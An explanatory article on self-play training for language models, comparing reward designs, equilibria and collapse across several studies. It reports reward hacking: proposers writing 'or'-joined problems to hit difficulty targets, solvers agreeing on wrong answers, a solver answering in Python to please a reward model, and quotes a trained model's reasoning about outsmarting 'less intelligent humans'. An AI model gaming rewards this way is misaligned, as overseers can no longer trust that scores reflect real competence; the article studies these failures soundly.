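In self-play, the rules of Go determine which positions can arise and who has won. SPIRAL trained on existing games, whose rules do the same, but a language model can also invent its own tasks. In proposer-solver self-play, one copy of a model, the proposer, writes problems, and another copy, the solver, tries to solve them. Developers hope that the problems will get harder as the solver improves, so that training no longer depends on people to supply them. But without fixed rules, something else has to ensure that a problem makes sense and has a known answer.

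### Two players whose rewards don't cancel

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Python to check both the tasks and the answers. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver must then supply a missing part: the output, an input that would produce it, or a program that fits several examples. A task enters training only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output when run twice.

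The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is 1 − s if the solver succeeds at least once, and 0 if it never does. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, instead pay their proposer the most when half the attempts succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − 2 × |s − 1/2|

Without the methods' additional penalties, for example for badly formatted output, the average rewards are:

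| Attempts that succeed | Solver | Proposer in Absolute Zero | Sum | Proposer in R-Zero | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In Absolute Zero, only the top row keeps the game from being constant-sum, and the method needs that exception. Without it, the minimax theorem would apply, but the proposer could win every time by setting a task that nobody can solve, such as reversing a cryptographic hash, and the solver would learn nothing.

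With the exception, the game has equilibria that are just as useless. Suppose the proposer always asks for the output of a program that returns its input unchanged, and the solver gets this right but fails every other task. The solver already earns the maximum, and the proposer earns 0 whatever task it sets. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although the model can do almost nothing.

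In *Position*, the slides of a conference talk, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe training in which the model also writes the tasks as "more like autonomous Curriculum Learning" than real self-play. They also state that it has no Nash equilibrium. That claim is too strong, but no theorem shows that such training reaches a good equilibrium.

Self-play can still work well for a while when the model writes its own tasks. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent without any human-written problems. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model.

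### When a vote or a reward model replaces Python

In R-Zero, a model writes mathematics problems, and no program supplies the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Suppose it answers 12 five times, 15 three times and something else twice. The label is 12, and training rewards the solver for answering 12 even if the right answer is 15.

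This question would also earn the proposer its full reward, because half the answers match the label. The proposer therefore learns to write questions that split the solver's answers, where a majority vote is least reliable. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated share of correct labels in R-Zero fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds. In VisPlay, a similar system for images, it fell from 72 to 61 per cent.

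Huang and colleagues keep only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. Dropping this filter lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7 per cent. With the filter, three rounds of training improved the model's mathematics score by about 6.5 points. But models of every size eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before it declined. The worsening labels are a likely cause.

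*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to ordinary requests, which is closer to alignment. The proposer writes a request, the solver responds several times, and a reward model scores the responses. The proposer's reward is the negative of the average score, so this game is zero-sum. In some runs, however, it degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". When one particular reward model was used, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code.

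To remedy this, they have the original model rate the quality of each exchange and add the rating to both players' rewards, so the game is no longer zero-sum. On AlpacaEval, the trained model won 40.6 per cent of comparisons with the original, against 40.1 per cent without the rating and 40.9 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions. A model compared with itself would score 33.3 per cent, because a third of the comparisons count as ties. Self-generated requests were therefore about as useful as existing ones, but the quality rating made little difference to the benchmark score.

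### Self-play as the production of training data

If no equilibrium guarantees progress, we need another theory of when it continues. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the talk, treats self-play as a way to produce training data. The same network acts as proposer, solver and verifier. These roles can't create information that the network lacks, but they can turn what it has into a form it can learn from. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer can therefore use little computation to create a problem whose answer it knows but the solver has to work out.

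To measure what a model can learn from data, Liu and colleagues use a recent quantity called epiplexity. Among all models P within a fixed budget of size and computation, take the one that minimises

length of P's description + average of log(1 / P(data))

The first term is epiplexity, the amount of structure the model has to store to predict the data. The second is what still looks random to the model. A page of zeros contains little of either, while a record of coin tosses contains randomness but no structure. The budget matters because an encrypted message looks random to a model that can't decrypt it. To estimate epiplexity, Liu and colleagues train a model on the data and add up how much its prediction error on each token falls from when it first sees the token to the end of training.

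They argue that progress continues only if this quantity rises from round to round, which requires three things. Writing and checking problems must stay easier than solving them, and each improvement in the solver must be passed back to the proposer and verifier. The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning, because data too complex for it are only noise. And the system must seek outside information suited to its current abilities, since a closed loop or a fixed collection of texts eventually runs out of new information.

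When Liu and colleagues trained a model with Absolute Zero's tasks, epiplexity fluctuated strongly between rounds instead of rising, and the solver's ability declined, which fits their diagnosis. But they didn't build a system that meets all three requirements, so the "only" in their title is a conjecture. They acknowledge that epiplexity is a new measure, that some of the structure it counts may be useless for the task, and that the first requirement currently works only where answers are easy to verify.

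Other experiments support the need for outside information. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a system for geospatial reasoning, test accuracy rose from 63.2 to 71.3 per cent over six rounds. Accuracy was levelling off by then, but kept improving when the pool of data grew. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human-written examples to keep its tasks grounded. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts from a small set of labelled problems, and its model's labels became more accurate over three rounds. But Yu, Mou and colleagues used the same settings in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) and found that rounds after the third brought little gain or made the model worse.

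### A filter that checks only whether a program runs

Most attempts to prevent collapse change the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters more which tasks are allowed into training. The same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote a Python function and an input as the proposer and predicted the printed output as the solver.

With the filter on, a task was admitted only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With it off, any task in a readable format was admitted. Pu and colleagues combined these two filter settings with two rewards for the solver. A grounded reward compares each answer with Python's output. A self-agreement reward instead gives each answer a score equal to its share of 16 attempts. If 12 of the 16 answers are "7", each of those gets 0.75, while an answer that appears only once gets 1/16.

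The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed. In the grounded version, Python's output determined whether the solver had failed, while in the other version the proposer's own claim about the output determined it. The table gives the final accuracy on output prediction and on a second task in a simpler language.

| Filter | Proposer's reward relies on | Solver's reward relies on | Python | Simpler language |
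|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Python or interpreter | Python or interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Python or interpreter | self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | its own claim | self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Python or interpreter | Python or interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | its own claim | Python or interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Python or interpreter | self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
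| Off | its own claim | self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter, a Python solver that never saw a correct answer during training did almost as well as one graded against correct answers. Without it, accuracy ended near zero under every combination of rewards, and accuracy on predicting inputs and writing programs collapsed as well.

The self-agreement runs failed because giving the same answer every time is easier than answering correctly. Within about 200 steps, nearly all the solver's answers agreed and nearly all were wrong. Learning then stops, because the training method compares the 16 answers with one another, and identical answers earn identical rewards.

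The solvers with a grounded reward failed for a different reason. The proposer wrote programs whose output depends on things like Python's random ordering of some collections, so the recorded output was often one of several possible outputs. Matching it was partly luck, and the solvers no longer learned anything from the reward. This explains why they stopped improving, but less clearly why their accuracy fell below its starting level.

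The filter doesn't remove the incentive to agree on a wrong answer. A solver that always answered "7" would still earn the full self-agreement reward on programs the filter admits. The solvers didn't settle on this in up to 700 steps, but that doesn't guarantee that they never would. The self-agreement reward uses no correct answers, but the filter uses Python, so these runs did have an outside check.

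### Rules can do the filter's work

The simpler language was a control. It has two whole-number variables and 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else. Its interpreter is deterministic and returns a single whole number, so no output is ambiguous. The base model also hadn't seen the language before.

Here the solvers with a grounded reward didn't collapse without the filter, but they didn't clearly learn either. They scored 0.50 and 0.58 on a test of 150 expressions, and the differences from the original 0.53 could be due to chance. Only the self-agreement runs got much worse. Pu and colleagues conclude that a deterministic interpreter acts as an implicit filter. Go's rules also act as one, since a program can't train on an illegal position or a game whose result depends on chance.

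But the unfiltered self-agreement runs still collapsed in the control language, where every valid expression has exactly one answer, so the explicit filter must do more than remove ambiguity. It also removes expressions that fail, for example by dividing by zero. The model's 16 attempts at such an expression can agree on an answer even though there is no right one.

### A small leak, and a proposer that knows the truth

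In the runs where neither reward relied on Python, Pu and colleagues then let a random share of the failing programs through the filter. When they admitted none, the solver's self-agreement exceeded its training accuracy by 0.16. Admitting 5 per cent widened this gap to 0.44, but accuracy on the output-prediction test hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 per cent, but fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent.

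A broader test, which averaged scores across several kinds of task, masked the collapse. At a leak rate of 40 per cent, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70 per cent. A developer who watched only this average would have missed that the model could no longer do the task it was training on.

Loosening the filter later didn't help. One run used the strict filter for 150 steps and then allowed a leak of 5 per cent. At step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. It also did much worse than the run with the same leak from the beginning, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

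With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreeing with itself, the model collapsed onto shared wrong answers in fewer steps when Python graded the proposer's tasks than when the tasks were graded against the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for a solver to agree with itself, whether or not it is right. With the filter on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67. The effect may not be general, because in the control language the run with the grounded proposer ended higher than the ungrounded one, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

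### Valid problems can still be useless

A strict filter prevented collapse but not stagnation. Late in the strictly filtered self-agreement run, less than 1 per cent of the proposer's output entered the training pool. In the fully grounded run, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly from old tasks until about step 440, and hardly at all after that.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows what else can go wrong when the checking is exact. Its system proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every proof, and aims to solve as many of 3,323 fixed problems as possible. For each unsolved problem, the proposer writes an easier related one. The proposer gets a higher reward for problems that the solver only sometimes proves.

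When trained with this reward alone, the proposer learned to write long statements that joined many claims with "or", which was an easy way to make problems moderately difficult. Over 80 per cent of its problems eventually had this form, compared with less than 10 per cent of the target problems. Lean could check the proofs, and the solver could prove many more of these problems than before, but they didn't help it prove the target problems.

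Bailey and colleagues address this by adding a guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that rates how relevant and how clearly stated each problem is. The guide kept the problems similar to the targets and raised the estimated long-run share of solved problems from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent. This gain of 1.6 points is small, given that the estimates vary by about 1.1 points. The researchers wrote the guide's instructions after looking through generated problems for flaws, so human judgement about what makes a good problem shaped its ratings.

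The link to real problems mattered more. When the proposer received no target problems and no ratings, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the proposer avoided degenerate problems, but the solver soon mastered everything the proposer wrote. The solver can also cause a plateau. With one common training method, its answers to a given problem became nearly identical, so it solved the problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it can't learn.

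The full method solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, are more sceptical about what such training adds. Two small models trained with Absolute Zero beat the original models with a few attempts per problem, but not with many. Self-play had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. Chae and colleagues argue that self-play can't find solutions to which the original model gives no probability. But a language model gives every text some probability, so in practice self-play is limited by which solutions the model happens to sample, and well-chosen easier problems can change that. Chae and colleagues also found that R-Zero's rule of aiming for a 50 per cent success rate slightly lowered accuracy when used in Absolute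 Zero.

### Requests that no program can check

Alignment involves tasks such as advising someone after a bereavement or refusing a dangerous request without insulting the person. A code interpreter can't check whether such a task is well posed or whether an answer is good. Yu and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play and found that most concern areas with checkable answers.

Self-generated requests can easily become impossible to fulfil. After 1,000 training steps, the proposer in Language Self-Play wrote a request for instructions for a submarine that dives to 100 metres using a single 12-litre scuba tank. A useful response would explain why this won't work. But the reward model scores whatever the solver writes, and nothing keeps the request out of training.

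The warning about self-agreement probably applies to alignment too, since it held in both of Pu and colleagues' languages and R-Zero's labels also deteriorated. Agreement is an even weaker sign of quality for open-ended requests, because a model that gives everyone the same polite refusal would score perfectly on self-agreement.

It is much less certain that a filter can fix such training. The filter would have to be people or another language model, and models are easily misled. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone favoured the worse answer. Their average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 per cent, at best about as good as chance. Giving them a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the answer, raised this to between 64 and 84 per cent. But a request that a model has just invented comes without a rubric, so a person or a model has to write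 one.

In Pu and colleagues' experiments, bad tasks leaked through the filter at random, so the proposer couldn't learn to cause the leaks. When a language model does the filtering, its mistakes depend on what a request looks like. A proposer rewarded more for certain requests could therefore learn which bad ones get through, just as policies learn to exploit a judge that scores their answers. So the leak rates in those experiments don't show that a filter can safely let through a fifth of the bad tasks, and none of these studies measures how strict a filter would have to be against such a proposer.

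Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful because people learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their own answers imperfectly. Researchers are already trying this with language models. *G-Zero* (2026) uses self-play for open-ended writing without starting data, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a proposer, a solver and a judge together.

Correct answers also don't ensure good behaviour. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero, where Python checks every task, occasionally produced worrying reasoning. In an example that Yu and colleagues quote, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This text had no effect on whether Python accepted the answer.
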